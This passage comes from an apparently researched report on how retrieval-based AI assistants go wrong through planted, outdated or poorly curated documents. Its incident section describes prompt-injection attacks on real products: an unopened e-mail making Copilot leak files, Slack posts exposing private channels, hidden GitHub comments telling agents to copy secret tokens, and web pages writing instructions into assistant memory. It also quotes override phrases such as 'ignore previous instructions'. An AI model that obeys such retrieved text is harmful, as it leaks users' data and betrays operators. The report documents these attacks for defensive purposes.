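Source weighting overturns the majority only if the weights differ enough. A group of n weak sources, each with weight w, outweighs one strong source with weight W whenever nw > W. Five pages weighted 0.20 would therefore outweigh one page weighted 0.90. An attacker who can keep adding pages can defeat any fixed positive weights.

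ReliabilityRAG's version for larger sets of documents repeatedly draws small samples, favouring documents with more weight, and then combines the answers. In tests, Shen and colleagues gave each document 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it. With those weights, the policy would have only 29% of the total weight even if it ranked first, so the old limit would still have the advantage.

Sometimes the majority should win. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. One source is right 90% of the time and three independent sources are each right 70% of the time. If the three agree with one another against the strong source, the odds that they are right are

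(0.1 × 0.7³) : (0.9 × 0.3³) = 0.0343 : 0.0243

which gives them a 59% chance of being right. If two of the three merely copied the other, they count as one source, and the chance falls to 21%. The software therefore needs to know where the documents came from as well as how reliable they are. For the hotel limit, an authoritative version makes this calculation unnecessary.

### Checking documents at retrieval

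A rule that favours the policy works only if the software can recognise the genuine policy. When the finance department approves the policy, the operator could record a digest of each passage along with its issuer and version. The software would recompute the digest whenever it retrieved a passage and withhold any passage that didn't match. This check would detect later alterations but not a passage that was false from the start.

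Other systems rate a source by its past performance. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates each source's score according to how its documents contribute to answers, and secures the scores on a blockchain. The blockchain can protect a score from tampering, but it can't show that the score was fair. A source could also supply accurate documents for months, then use its good score to spread a false one.

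### What readers can check

Readers are a weak final check on an answer, partly because source labels influence them too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and three models, including GPT-5.2, judged the logic of the same comments under different source labels. The labels biased the people more than the models. A reader who sees "finance department" under an answer may therefore accept it without opening the document.

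Readers can open a citation to check whether the document supports the claim. This check is useful because models also make claims that their documents don't support, as Cheng and colleagues' grounding test suggests. But the old wiki page fully supports an answer of 120 euros, so readers would also need to see the policy that the model didn't use to discover the mistake. An assistant could help by showing conflicting documents alongside the one it followed.

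Operators can measure how well this check works in their own system by logging how often readers open citations and having staff compare a sample of claims with the cited passages. If few readers open the citations, operators can't count on readers to report errors, and staff should check more answers.

### Forged labels and established publishers

Anyone who can write a document's source label can make the source seem more reliable than it is. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker could evade their method by giving misleading text a high-reliability label. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could imitate a trusted name, since models associate similar-looking names with the same source. If a planted page contains the line "Issued by the finance department" and the software takes the issuer from the page, source weighting makes the attack stronger.

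A document's label is only as trustworthy as its chain of custody. The issuer has to come from a protected register, as with the condition of competent origin, and the software has to carry the label unchanged through every copy. Pages from the open web rarely meet these requirements, so their labels deserve less weight.

One objection to source weighting is that it entrenches established publishers. Good custody doesn't answer this objection, because those publishers' labels are genuine. Song and colleagues warn that if models' choices feed into later training, favoured sites could gain more visibility while equally good ones go unnoticed. Schuster and colleagues generally support trust in institutions, but note that lobbyists can capture them and that marginalised people may sometimes be more credible than the official account. For example, a hospital's report on a complaint may deserve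 less trust than the patient's letter.

The objection matters less for a hotel limit, which the finance department has the authority to set, than for a disputed question of fact. An operator can therefore give an office's documents priority only on the rules that office is responsible for. For disputed facts, the assistant can report each source's claim and author rather than choose an answer using a single ranking of publishers.

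## Incidents and measurements in deployed systems

Laboratory tests measure how often a planted document works once it is in the corpus, but they can't show who plants documents in deployed systems or what happens as a result. The evidence on those questions comes from security companies that look for flaws in real products, auditors who question public chatbots, and researchers who search the live web for text meant to steer AI systems.

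### An e-mail that nobody opened

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mailbox as well as internal files, sites and chats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A stranger can therefore add to its corpus by sending the user an e-mail.

Aim Labs, a security research group, found that a single e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data. The group named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June. The recipient didn't have to open the message or click anything. Copilot could retrieve it while answering an ordinary question, treat its text as instructions, and send material from the user's files to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral note in *EchoLeak* that the attacker did not need to log in to anything.

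In this attack, Copilot's permissions worked as intended and it retrieved only what the user was entitled to see, but it then passed some of that data to someone who wasn't. Controlling who can write to the corpus offers little help, because a mailbox is meant to receive messages from outsiders. The system failed the condition of limited effect, since text in a retrieved message could cause the assistant to send data out of the company.

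Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to the entry for CVE-2025-32711 in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because its score did not count effects beyond Copilot itself. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none". Microsoft also said no attacker had reached users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It did affect a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

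In *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), the same team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, announced three more ways an e-mail could make Copilot give away data. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the data could leave through images Copilot displayed, documents it created or code it ran. Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions stopped none of the three attacks. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft repaired the one involving code, which it rated the most serious, on 17 September and the other two in mid-November, about three months after the last report. Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

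The EchoLeak fixes blocked one route for leaking data but did not stop malicious text from reaching Copilot. Copilot then gained new abilities, each of which attackers could misuse through retrieved text. The condition of limited effect requires an operator to list every action an assistant can take, so the operator has to update that list with every new feature.

An assistant can leak data even when no document in its corpus is malicious. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* describes SearchLeak, a flaw that the security company Varonis published in June 2026. It could expose the same kinds of data as EchoLeak, but the hostile instructions arrived in a link that the victim clicked, not in a stored document, so checking the documents would not have prevented it.

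### A post in a public channel

Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, answers employees' questions about their colleagues' messages. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that an attacker could make it reveal what another user had written in a private channel by posting instructions in a public channel, even one the victim had not joined. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) lists unauthorised access to data and phishing, in which a false link tricks a user into giving up a password, as possible results.

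Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor went public, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. SC Magazine's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* emphasises that the attacker needed an account in the victim's own workspace. That makes the flaw less dangerous than EchoLeak, which anyone with an e-mail address could exploit. But PromptArmor pointed out that Slack AI, which had ingested only messages, began reading uploaded files on 14 August. An employee could then bring an outsider's text into the corpus by uploading a document.

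Slack AI could have fully met the condition of controlled writing, because a colleague who posts in a public channel is an authorised writer. It still failed the condition of limited effect, because one user's post could determine what the assistant did with another user's private messages.

### Attempts on live projects

Researchers found all these flaws by looking for them, and none has a known victim. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful theft might leave nothing for the user to notice, and CISA's entry on EchoLeak shows only that the agency knew of no exploitation at the time. The researchers also have a commercial interest in alarming cases (Cato, for example, sells products that protect AI systems), but the vendors thought the flaws were real enough to fix.

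In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined text on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, to find out whether anyone attempts such attacks. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text that those agents read. The study covers about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. Software picked out text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive, two language models classified it, and the researchers reviewed every remaining case by hand.

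They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. In one, from July 2026, a visitor to Google's Gemini command-line tool project filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about a crash. A hidden comment in the report told the project's agent to copy out a secret access token. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted agents that maintainers used for their own projects. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read about how the project worked.

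Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked when software removed the hidden comments before the model read the text.

The rate of one in 3.3 million is probably too low an estimate for any single organisation. Attackers choose their targets, and a project whose agent holds valuable passwords will attract more of them than an abandoned hobby project. The count also leaves out hostile instructions in plain view. On the other hand, the study defines an attack by whom it would harm, regardless of who wrote it, so a security tester who tried a payload on someone else's project without permission would count as an attacker.

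In the Gemini case, the maintainer and the agent read different documents because the software passed on text that no human reader would see. This was a failure of documented copying, since nobody had decided that the software should pass on that text. If an agent had then obeyed the text, limited effect would have failed as well.

### Notes that an assistant writes for itself

Some assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next and retrieve them when they seem relevant. The notes form a small retrieval corpus that the assistant itself writes. If an attacker can influence one note, the effect outlasts the conversation where it began.

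Varonis found a flaw, which it called CoSnitch, in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could make it store an attacker's instructions in its memory. United Nations University explains that these instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device. To remove them, users had to review and reset Copilot's memory settings, which few ever do. The instructions could steer later answers, make Copilot withhold information or make a real security warning look harmless. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

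Controlled writing failed here, since a stranger's web page could in effect write to the user's private corpus. A log of the memory would have listed the assistant as the writer. Identity and unbroken custody also matter, because taking down a hostile page does not remove the notes it produced, and nobody can find those notes unless each one carries the address of the page it came from.

CoSnitch was a demonstration, but some businesses have tried the same idea on real users. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had hidden more than 50 different instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often an assistant stored an instruction or acted on it later.

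Besides the 43 attacks, Nakibly and Babo found more than 2,200 other pieces of hidden text on GitHub aimed at AI systems. Most came from projects coordinating their own agents, which used hidden markers in public threads to claim tasks, hand over work and store instructions. This practice grew fivefold in four months. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment on a thread can write an identical marker, so an agent that trusts one without checking which account posted it may accept a forged approval. The unmet condition would be controlled writing, and the projects could meet it by keeping approvals somewhere only their own agents can write.

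### Hidden instructions on the open web

Web pages also contain instructions for AI systems, though most are not attempts at theft. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, a public web archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and then removed false matches by hand or in groups. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found about 3,300 more through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

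The table shows what the instructions were for. One instruction can have more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
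| Promote a person, product or page | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the operator's instructions |

In the Common Crawl sample, about 80% of the instructions came from the site's operator, and many operators seem to have wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their content. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. One site used the same text on 540 pages to tell AI systems that the page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other. An assistant that believed such a page would have accepted a document's own claim to authority, which the condition of competent origin is meant to prevent.

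Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing these instructions, and few of the models followed them. Some smaller models did so in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which shows, for instance, whether a sentence is in a hidden field.

Documenting how text is copied into a corpus helps more against hidden instructions than against planted falsehoods, because plain-text extraction can turn a hidden comment into an ordinary sentence. An ingestion program can prevent this by keeping only the text a human reader would see, but it would still let visible instructions through. On GitHub, removing hidden comments was enough to stop every attack.

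Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It scanned several versions of Common Crawl, used its Gemini model to classify suspicious pages, and had people check the results. It found pranks, notes on how to summarise a page, attempts to turn crawlers away, and businesses trying to get AI assistants to recommend them. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many pages this involved, so the rise could reflect many new pages or only a handful.

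Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought that identical texts on several sites suggested organised tools.

These counts are low estimates, because a phrase list matches only the wording its makers thought of and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Phrase lists also need a lot of checking by hand. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it.

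### Pages that only make a claim

A page can steer an answer without any hidden instruction. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He had invented both the ranking and the championship it cited. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking when asked about the subject, although Anthropic's Claude did not. One journalist's test can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a single page by an interested party may be enough to steer an answer when nobody else has written about the question, much as one planted passage was enough in the laboratory.

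Counts of injections would exclude Germain's page, because it contained only false statements and no injected instructions. They would also exclude a company's article naming its own product as the best of ten. Neither page has a competent origin, because the writer has an interest in the answer and nobody has checked the claim.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a large group of sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a Moscow-based operation that spreads false claims, more to influence what chatbots say than to reach human readers. That description comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

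In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who openly wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers.

Academic researchers who audited four chatbots later that year found much less disinformation. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers described their audit as preliminary and narrow.

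The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims it already knew the network was promoting, and it wrote a third of its prompts in the role of a propagandist. Its figure is a fair measure of how chatbots perform in adversarial tests but a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. Chatbots also change quickly, so neither figure is good evidence about the systems available in late 2026.

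The academic researchers thought that the false answers came more from gaps in coverage than from successful manipulation. If no reliable outlet has written about an obscure claim, the network's pages may be the only close match, and a retriever that returns the best matches will return them, however poor. The researchers concluded that publishing better information on neglected subjects would help more than warnings about foreign interference.

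The two explanations are compatible, because a gap in reliable coverage makes planting a page worthwhile. A propagandist who understood retrieval would look for subjects that reliable outlets had ignored, and Germain's hot-dog ranking relied on the same kind of gap.

Whenever a chatbot relied on the network's pages, it used sources that lacked competent origin. But none of the eight conditions covers the gap itself, because they describe only the documents in a corpus and how software uses them. A corpus could meet all eight and still hold nothing reliable on a user's question. The operator can reduce the danger by having the assistant decline to answer unless at least one retrieved passage comes from an approved source. Users would then get fewer answers on obscure subjects, which seems acceptable for medical or political questions.

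### Wrong answers without an attacker

Gaps in coverage cause errors even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results for users in the United States. Some of the summaries soon became notorious. One included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, and another included advice to eat at least one small rock a day.

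Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained some of these errors at the end of the month. The retrieval corpus was the web as ranked by Google's search engine, and it included jokes. Reid traced the advice about glue to sarcastic posts in discussion forums. The advice about eating rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, so the search engine had little else to retrieve. In response, Google limited satire and humour in the summaries and made less use of forum posts that could give misleading advice.

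The summary about rocks was faithful to its source, so it would have passed a grounding test. But it lacked competent origin, because no geologist or doctor had backed the advice. It also lacked context at use. Readers of a satirical newspaper know its articles are jokes, but republication on a technical company's site made this one look more serious, and the summary dropped any remaining signs of the joke. Nobody had forged anything or meant to mislead a machine.

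The public learned of these mistakes because millions of people could type the same question and post a screenshot of the answer. Errors in a company's internal assistant are less visible. If the assistant quotes last year's hotel limit, an employee may have to pay the part of the bill that the company won't reimburse, and neither may ever trace the error to an old wiki page. Vulnerability databases won't contain the case either, because they collect flaws that an attacker could exploit. Published incidents therefore probably make attacks look more common than they are, relative to ordinary neglect of documents.

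## How organisations curate the documents their assistants use

Ordinary neglect of documents seldom appears in incident reports, so much of what researchers know about it comes from interviews with people who build assistants for companies. These builders describe a fair amount of checking before a document enters the corpus and much less attention to it afterwards.

### Four interview studies

*Data Governance Practices for Generative AI Powered Organizational Knowledge Management Systems* (Friedrich, Akbari and Fürstenau) examines assistants at six companies in the DAX 40, the index of Germany's largest listed firms. The study draws on project documents and seven interviews, mostly with engineers and project leads. The assistants included a chatbot for customer-support staff, one for human-resources questions and a trial of Microsoft's Copilot. Two of the six had been in use for over a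 year, and the other four were prototypes or trials.

The other researchers interviewed more people but looked less closely at each firm. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, by Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues, draws on interviews with 13 practitioners, mostly in Europe, between April and June 2025. Twelve rated their systems below level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which suggests that most were still prototypes. *Beyond Technical Optimisation*, Bruinsma's 2026 master's thesis at Leiden University, draws on 14 interviews about systems in organisations with more than 250 employees. Nine of the interviewees worked for the same consultancy, though for many different clients. *Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Müller, Holstein and colleagues (2025), draws on interviews with 16 people at two large IT service companies about the systems they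 build for customers.

Nearly everyone in these studies builds assistants or advises on them, and few write the documents the assistants use. A builder whose assistant gives poor answers has a reason to blame the documents. One consultant told Bruinsma that if he didn't mention bad data until the end of a project, clients concluded that his team had done poor work. Employees who built assistants for their own firms describe many of the same problems, which makes the complaints about documents more believable. But none of the researchers measured how many wrong answers came from bad documents and how many from the software.

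### Documents as the main obstacle

Bruinsma concluded that an assistant's success depends more on the organisation, especially the quality of its documents and its control over them, than on technical design. Twelve of the 14 interviewees discussed the quality or ownership of documents. One developer said his biggest problem was keeping the data up to date, which he considered a classic information management problem. Bruinsma began with mostly technical questions but asked fewer after the first four interviews, because practitioners did not see technology as the main barrier. The change was sensible, but it gave later interviewees less opportunity to disagree with that view.

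Müller and colleagues sorted the problems by the step at which they arise. They report 15 dimensions of data quality in their abstract and 26 challenges in their results. Twelve of the challenges arise in the first step, when a company gathers documents from its various systems. These include outdated versions, duplicates and unclear ownership. The higher count doesn't prove that this step causes more wrong answers, since it depends partly on how the researchers divided up the problems. But later steps can't repair some of these faults. One interviewee pointed out that a collection of German contracts is enough for questions about Germany, but leaves gaps once the company wants to use the assistant in the Middle East.

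### What six German firms had in place

Friedrich and colleagues recorded 43 practices across the six firms and merged similar ones into 17 types. Thirty-four of the 43 were in place. The firms had only discussed, planned or begun to develop the other nine.

| Practice | Firms with it in place | Firms only planning or discussing it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual checks of documents | 5 | 0 |
| Access controls on indexed passages | 4 | 0 |
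| Logs of prompts and answers | 4 | 0 |
| Review and approval before data goes in | 3 | 0 |
| Catalogue of document collections, with contacts | 2 | 0 |
| Named responsibility for quality | 2 | 0 |
| Glossary of the firm's abbreviations | 2 | 0 |
| Rules on which data may go in | 2 | 0 |
| Procedures for assessing accuracy | 2 | 1 |
| Document templates | 2 | 1 |
| Removal or masking of sensitive data | 2 | 2 |
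| Extra descriptive tags | 1 | 0 |
| Central document store | 1 | 1 |
| Trust score for each document | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity classes | 1 | 1 |
| Glossary of data terms | 0 | 1 |
| Hierarchical document structure | 0 | 1 |

The most common practice was manual checking, in which staff read documents before publication or while selecting them for the assistant. But four of the five firms that did this had not made anyone responsible for the documents' quality. A reviewer can approve a travel policy in March and have no duty to check it again when the hotel limit changes in September.

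Only one firm, a car company testing a human-resources chatbot, gave its documents a trust score. The model receives the score with the retrieved text, so the score helps only if the model uses it. A financial firm was planning something similar.

Most of the practices deal with existing documents. Only templates, which list all the information authors must supply, are aimed at how people write. Friedrich and colleagues were surprised to find almost no staff training. They suggest that firms may introduce it after a full launch, which four of the six had not reached, and that interviewees may have left it out because they were asked about direct contributions to success.

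Much of the work begins with existing files, and the car company's experience helps explain why. Its documents were scattered across stores that nobody managed, because the chatbot was the first system to use them. The company therefore had to catalogue where the documents were and whom to ask about them before it could choose which ones to use.

### Where the practices fall short

The firms weren't following the seven archival conditions, so their practices match the conditions only loosely.

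| Condition | Closest practices | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Descriptive tags, catalogues | A rule that every passage keeps its author and version |
| Competent origin | Named responsibility, accuracy checks, trust scores | A check that the issuer had authority over the subject |
| Controlled writing | Approval before inclusion, rules on eligible data | Limits on later changes, and a log of them |
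| Authoritative version | Central document store | A marker on the copy that governs |
| Documented copying | None | A record of what conversion loses |
| Unbroken custody | None | Removal of withdrawn text from every copy |
| Context at use | Glossaries, tags, trust scores | A passage's origin, shown to model and reader |

None of the 17 practices covers documented copying or unbroken custody, and they barely address which version is authoritative. A central store makes documents easier to find, but it can hold three versions of the same policy. Some practices are also less relevant than they sound. Access controls on passages restrict who may read them but don't restrict who may change the source. Logs of prompts and answers can help an operator investigate a wrong answer, but they don't show who edited the document it came from. Masking removes words from the text, so a firm that masks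 without recording the changes makes its copying harder to document.

The firms may have had safeguards that aren't on the list. For example, an IT department may restrict editing on a shared drive or remove deleted files from the index, and the assistant's builders may not think to mention it.

Other interviews suggest the gap in custody is real. Participants told Müller and colleagues that outdated text may stay in the index after somebody updates the source. The employees responsible for a document may not notice, because they can't see which indexed passages the assistant is using. Four of Bruinsma's interviewees had software that detects changed files and updates the index. Another, whose system collected new material every day, said users still expected documents to be available sooner than the software could process them. Until an updated document is processed, an assistant can keep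 answering from the old version.

### Why documents go untended

Every practice Friedrich and colleagues recorded took money and staff time to introduce and maintain. One financial firm considered arranging its documents in a hierarchy, which it expected to improve retrieval, but quickly decided the benefit would not justify the cost. Custody and version control are especially easy to postpone because they require work for as long as the assistant runs, whereas an entry check ends once the document is added.

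Trials can hide the cost of maintaining documents. One of Bruinsma's interviewees described an assistant that did well with a small, hand-picked collection and got worse when the project moved to the full set. In a trial, the builders can correct a few dozen files themselves. If managers base the budget on that trial, they may not fund the staff needed to maintain thousands.

Even a company that can afford to maintain its documents may not know whom to ask for corrections. The same interviewee, a consultant, said that when he asked a department to correct outdated information, he often heard that the person responsible had left the company. In other cases, employees relied on a different source and nobody updated the official master document. He recommended that each team maintain its own documents under central standards. Most of Bruinsma's detail about ownership comes from this one consultant,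 but Müller and colleagues also identified unclear responsibility as a problem in separate interviews.

Slite's *The Hidden Dangers of Stale Documentation in 2026* (2026) suggests another reason for neglect. Slite, which sells documentation software, argues that companies could live with poor documents because a reader who noticed something odd would ask a colleague. The interview studies contain examples that fit this explanation, in which an experienced colleague could quickly have cleared up the confusion. Some of Brehme and colleagues' participants found the same abbreviation used for different things, or could not tell whether two entries referred to the same person. One of them replaced the vector index with a knowledge graph, a map of named things and the links between them, to keep such cases apart. An engineer whom Müller and colleagues interviewed had to give the model a list explaining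 that a signal of 0 meant "not charging" and 1 meant that charging had begun.

These studies give little evidence that firms care more about leaks than about mistakes. Brehme and colleagues asked 13 people to rate 12 requirements out of ten. Data protection averaged 8.9 and answer quality 8.7, a negligible difference in such a small group. At the German firms, 16 of the 34 practices in place concerned sensitive data and 11 concerned content quality. But the researchers defined six types of practice for sensitive data and four for quality, so the average type was about equally common in both groups.

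Software can apply an access rule to every question, but checking accuracy depends largely on someone reading the document. Protecting data can also make a corpus less useful. At an industrial company testing Copilot, management wanted no customer data in AI systems, so the assistant could not use old project files. An employee thought searching those files for drafts and recommendations could have been one of the assistant's best uses.

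### How common outdated documents are

Slite asked 143 founders, managers and engineers for their worst stories about outdated documents. It reports that 76% had seen an AI tool at their company give a wrong answer because of an outdated document, and 41% of those said the wrong information had reached a customer.

These figures probably overstate the problem. People with a bad experience are more likely to answer a request for worst stories, and Slite sells a remedy. The 76% also counts a company whose assistant has made one such mistake the same as a company whose assistant has made a thousand. The individual stories are more informative. At one recruitment firm, an assistant used salary data from 2021 to recommend pay 15 to 20% below the market rate, and a recruiter passed the figure on to a client before anyone noticed. At a software studio, an assistant quoted an old price to a potential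 customer. A new price list had replaced the assistant's source document six months earlier, but the old document was still the closest match to the question.

The most common remedy, used by 37% of respondents, was to give each document a named owner. Scheduled reviews were used by 24%, mostly every quarter, and one in four respondents had no real system. Many of those with quarterly reviews admitted that mistakes still got through. If a rule changes the day after a review, the document can stay wrong for three months.

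A consultant interviewed by Bruinsma also described a client whose folders had no common structure and held several versions of the same document. Deleting every near-copy would be a mistake, however. Participants in the study by Müller and colleagues wanted to remove exact duplicates but saw value in similar documents that track a change over time, such as a series of exchange rates. Old travel policies are worth keeping for the same reason.

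Dzenuska and Rudzajs, in *Toward a knowledge management method for training customer support AI agents*, surveyed customer-support leaders at 20 software companies that had introduced AI agents or were doing so. Most had rewritten their help articles (90%) or restructured them (80%) to improve the agent's answers. The sample is small and covers one industry, but the survey asked what companies did, so the results don't depend on people recalling memorable failures. Internal notes may need more work than help articles, many of which are meant for customers who can't ask the author questions.

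A company can measure more directly how often its own assistant retrieves outdated passages. It could draw 100 retrieved passages at random from the assistant's logs and ask the responsible offices whether each was correct for the question at the time. If 12 were outdated, the true share would probably lie between about 7% and 20%. This estimate is rough but precise enough to tell whether the problem is serious.

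### A curation process for customer support

Dzenuska and Rudzajs, who both work in the software industry, also set out a method for preparing the documents behind a support assistant. Suppose that a company sells payroll software and its customers often ask, "Where can I see my payslip?" The company would proceed as follows:

1. It puts one person or team in charge, usually within customer support. A senior manager backs them, because they will need help from departments they don't control.
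2. The team lists frequent questions from the past 12 months of support requests, which is long enough to include seasonal ones. It also looks through customer surveys, e-mails and records of calls.
3. For each question, the team works out which events would change the answer. The payslip answer might change if a new release moves the menu or a regulation alters what a payslip must show.
4. The team identifies who would learn of each change first, perhaps the product manager for the payslip screen.
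5. Someone with experience of helping customers writes the article, using what that person knows. Support staff, customers and the AI agent all use the same article.
6. The team checks the article against 30 requirements on its content, metadata, structure and storage. A language model can do some of the checking and draft a new version, but a qualified person has to review it before customers or the agent can use it.

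The third and fourth steps connect each article to the events that could make it wrong, which an entry check does not do. Slite's report also recommends reviewing documents when something changes instead of waiting for a fixed date. A review date is still useful as a backup, in case the product manager forgets to report the new menu or leaves the company.

Using one article for everyone also means that a support worker who notices an error while helping a customer can get it corrected in the same text that the AI agent retrieves. If the agent had its own collection, the worker might never see the faulty version.

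Dzenuska and Rudzajs tried part of the method on ten articles at a European software company. The company's knowledge manager revised the articles to meet the requirements on content and metadata, then wrote two questions about each original article, with an ideal answer to each. An AI agent answered all 20 questions twice, once with the original articles and once with the revised ones. The answers based on the revised articles were closer to the ideal answers on two automatic measures of similarity and received higher human ratings for correctness.

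The test was small, and its design favoured the method because the same person revised the articles, chose the questions and decided what counted as a good answer. The human ratings matter here because automatic similarity measures can miss a serious error, such as a single wrong number. The researchers did not test whether a company could keep its articles up to date over months of software releases. That upkeep is the harder part of the job and the main reason for naming owners.

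### Whether curation is worth its cost

The value of looking after a document depends on how people use it. A company can estimate the yearly benefit as

benefit = n × Δp × h

where n is the number of answers a year that rely on the document, Δp is the reduction in the chance that such an answer is wrong, and h is the average cost of a wrong answer.

Suppose the assistant uses the hotel limit 400 times a year, regular reviews cut the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 2%, and each wrong answer costs 20 euros to sort out. The reviews save 400 × 0.08 × 20 = 640 euros a year, so they are well worth doing if they cost 50 euros. The same reviews of a page the assistant uses twice a year would save only 3.20 euros.

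Slite advises companies to start with the documents that people use most. This follows from this reasoning if errors in different documents cost about the same, but the costs often differ. If a hospital's assistant uses a page on a rare drug twice a year and an error would cost 10,000 euros, the same reduction in risk is worth 1,600 euros. A hospital should review that page however rarely it is used, because harm to a patient is more than a financial loss.

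Some of this work may become unnecessary as models and retrieval improve, and Friedrich and colleagues expect that some of the 17 practices could become obsolete. Glossaries of abbreviations are a likely candidate, because an agent that can search many files may find an abbreviation's meaning in another document. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude already did better with ordinary search tools than with a vector retriever. Better models may also cope with badly scanned tables that once needed cleaning up by hand. All six firms in Friedrich and colleagues' study used retrieval based on embeddings, and today's models are considerably more capable than those available when the interviews took place, no later than 2025.

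Supporters of curation reply that software can't make up for poor documents. Bruinsma's interviewees said so repeatedly, and EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for technology in higher education, argues that organising and documenting an institution's knowledge can make its AI tools more accurate. In Slite's own test of 41 questions about its company data, its search agent gave a top-rated answer 83% of the time, compared with 24% for a system that passed a model the closest passages from each connected tool. Slite presents this as evidence for a curated source, but the two systems also searched in different ways, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the documents.

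A better test would keep the model and retriever fixed and change the documents, as Dzenuska and Rudzajs did, then repeat this with a newer model. If the newer model did as well with neglected documents as with curated ones, the case for curation would be much weaker.

That result is plausible for questions of format and vocabulary, but unlikely where nobody has recorded the necessary fact. If the finance director raised the hotel limit in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, no retriever can find the new figure. If two pages give different limits and neither has an issuer or an end date, even a good model can only report the conflict. A stated end date would help the model choose, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, but someone with the authority to know the date has to supply it.

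Better models could reduce the work of curation even where they can't replace it. An agent could compare every page that mentions a limit on hotel spending, find the contradictions and send them to the finance department. Slite sells an agent of this kind, which drafts corrections for a person to approve. The approver still needs to check each draft carefully, because a mistaken correction accepted unread would enter the corpus with official approval.

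A company can also save money by leaving documents out. Participants in Brehme and colleagues' study recommended a separate assistant for each department or project, and the 11 of Bruinsma's interviewees who had worked on single-subject assistants also favoured a narrow scope. A developer of a company-wide assistant told Bruinsma that departments kept proposing new collections, many of them useful to only a few people. If a collection is small, the office that wrote it can realistically maintain it. With separate assistants, though, someone planning a trip to Lisbon might have to ask one about the hotel limit and another about security advice, and would need to know that both exist.

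## Certified repositories, official guidance and archives' own assistants

The main job of archives and research repositories is to look after documents, and some ask outsiders to check how well they do it. Their collections come closer to meeting the archival conditions than most companies' shared drives. When an assistant that uses such a collection makes mistakes, the cause is therefore more likely to be something that good record-keeping can't fix.

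### What a repository audit covers

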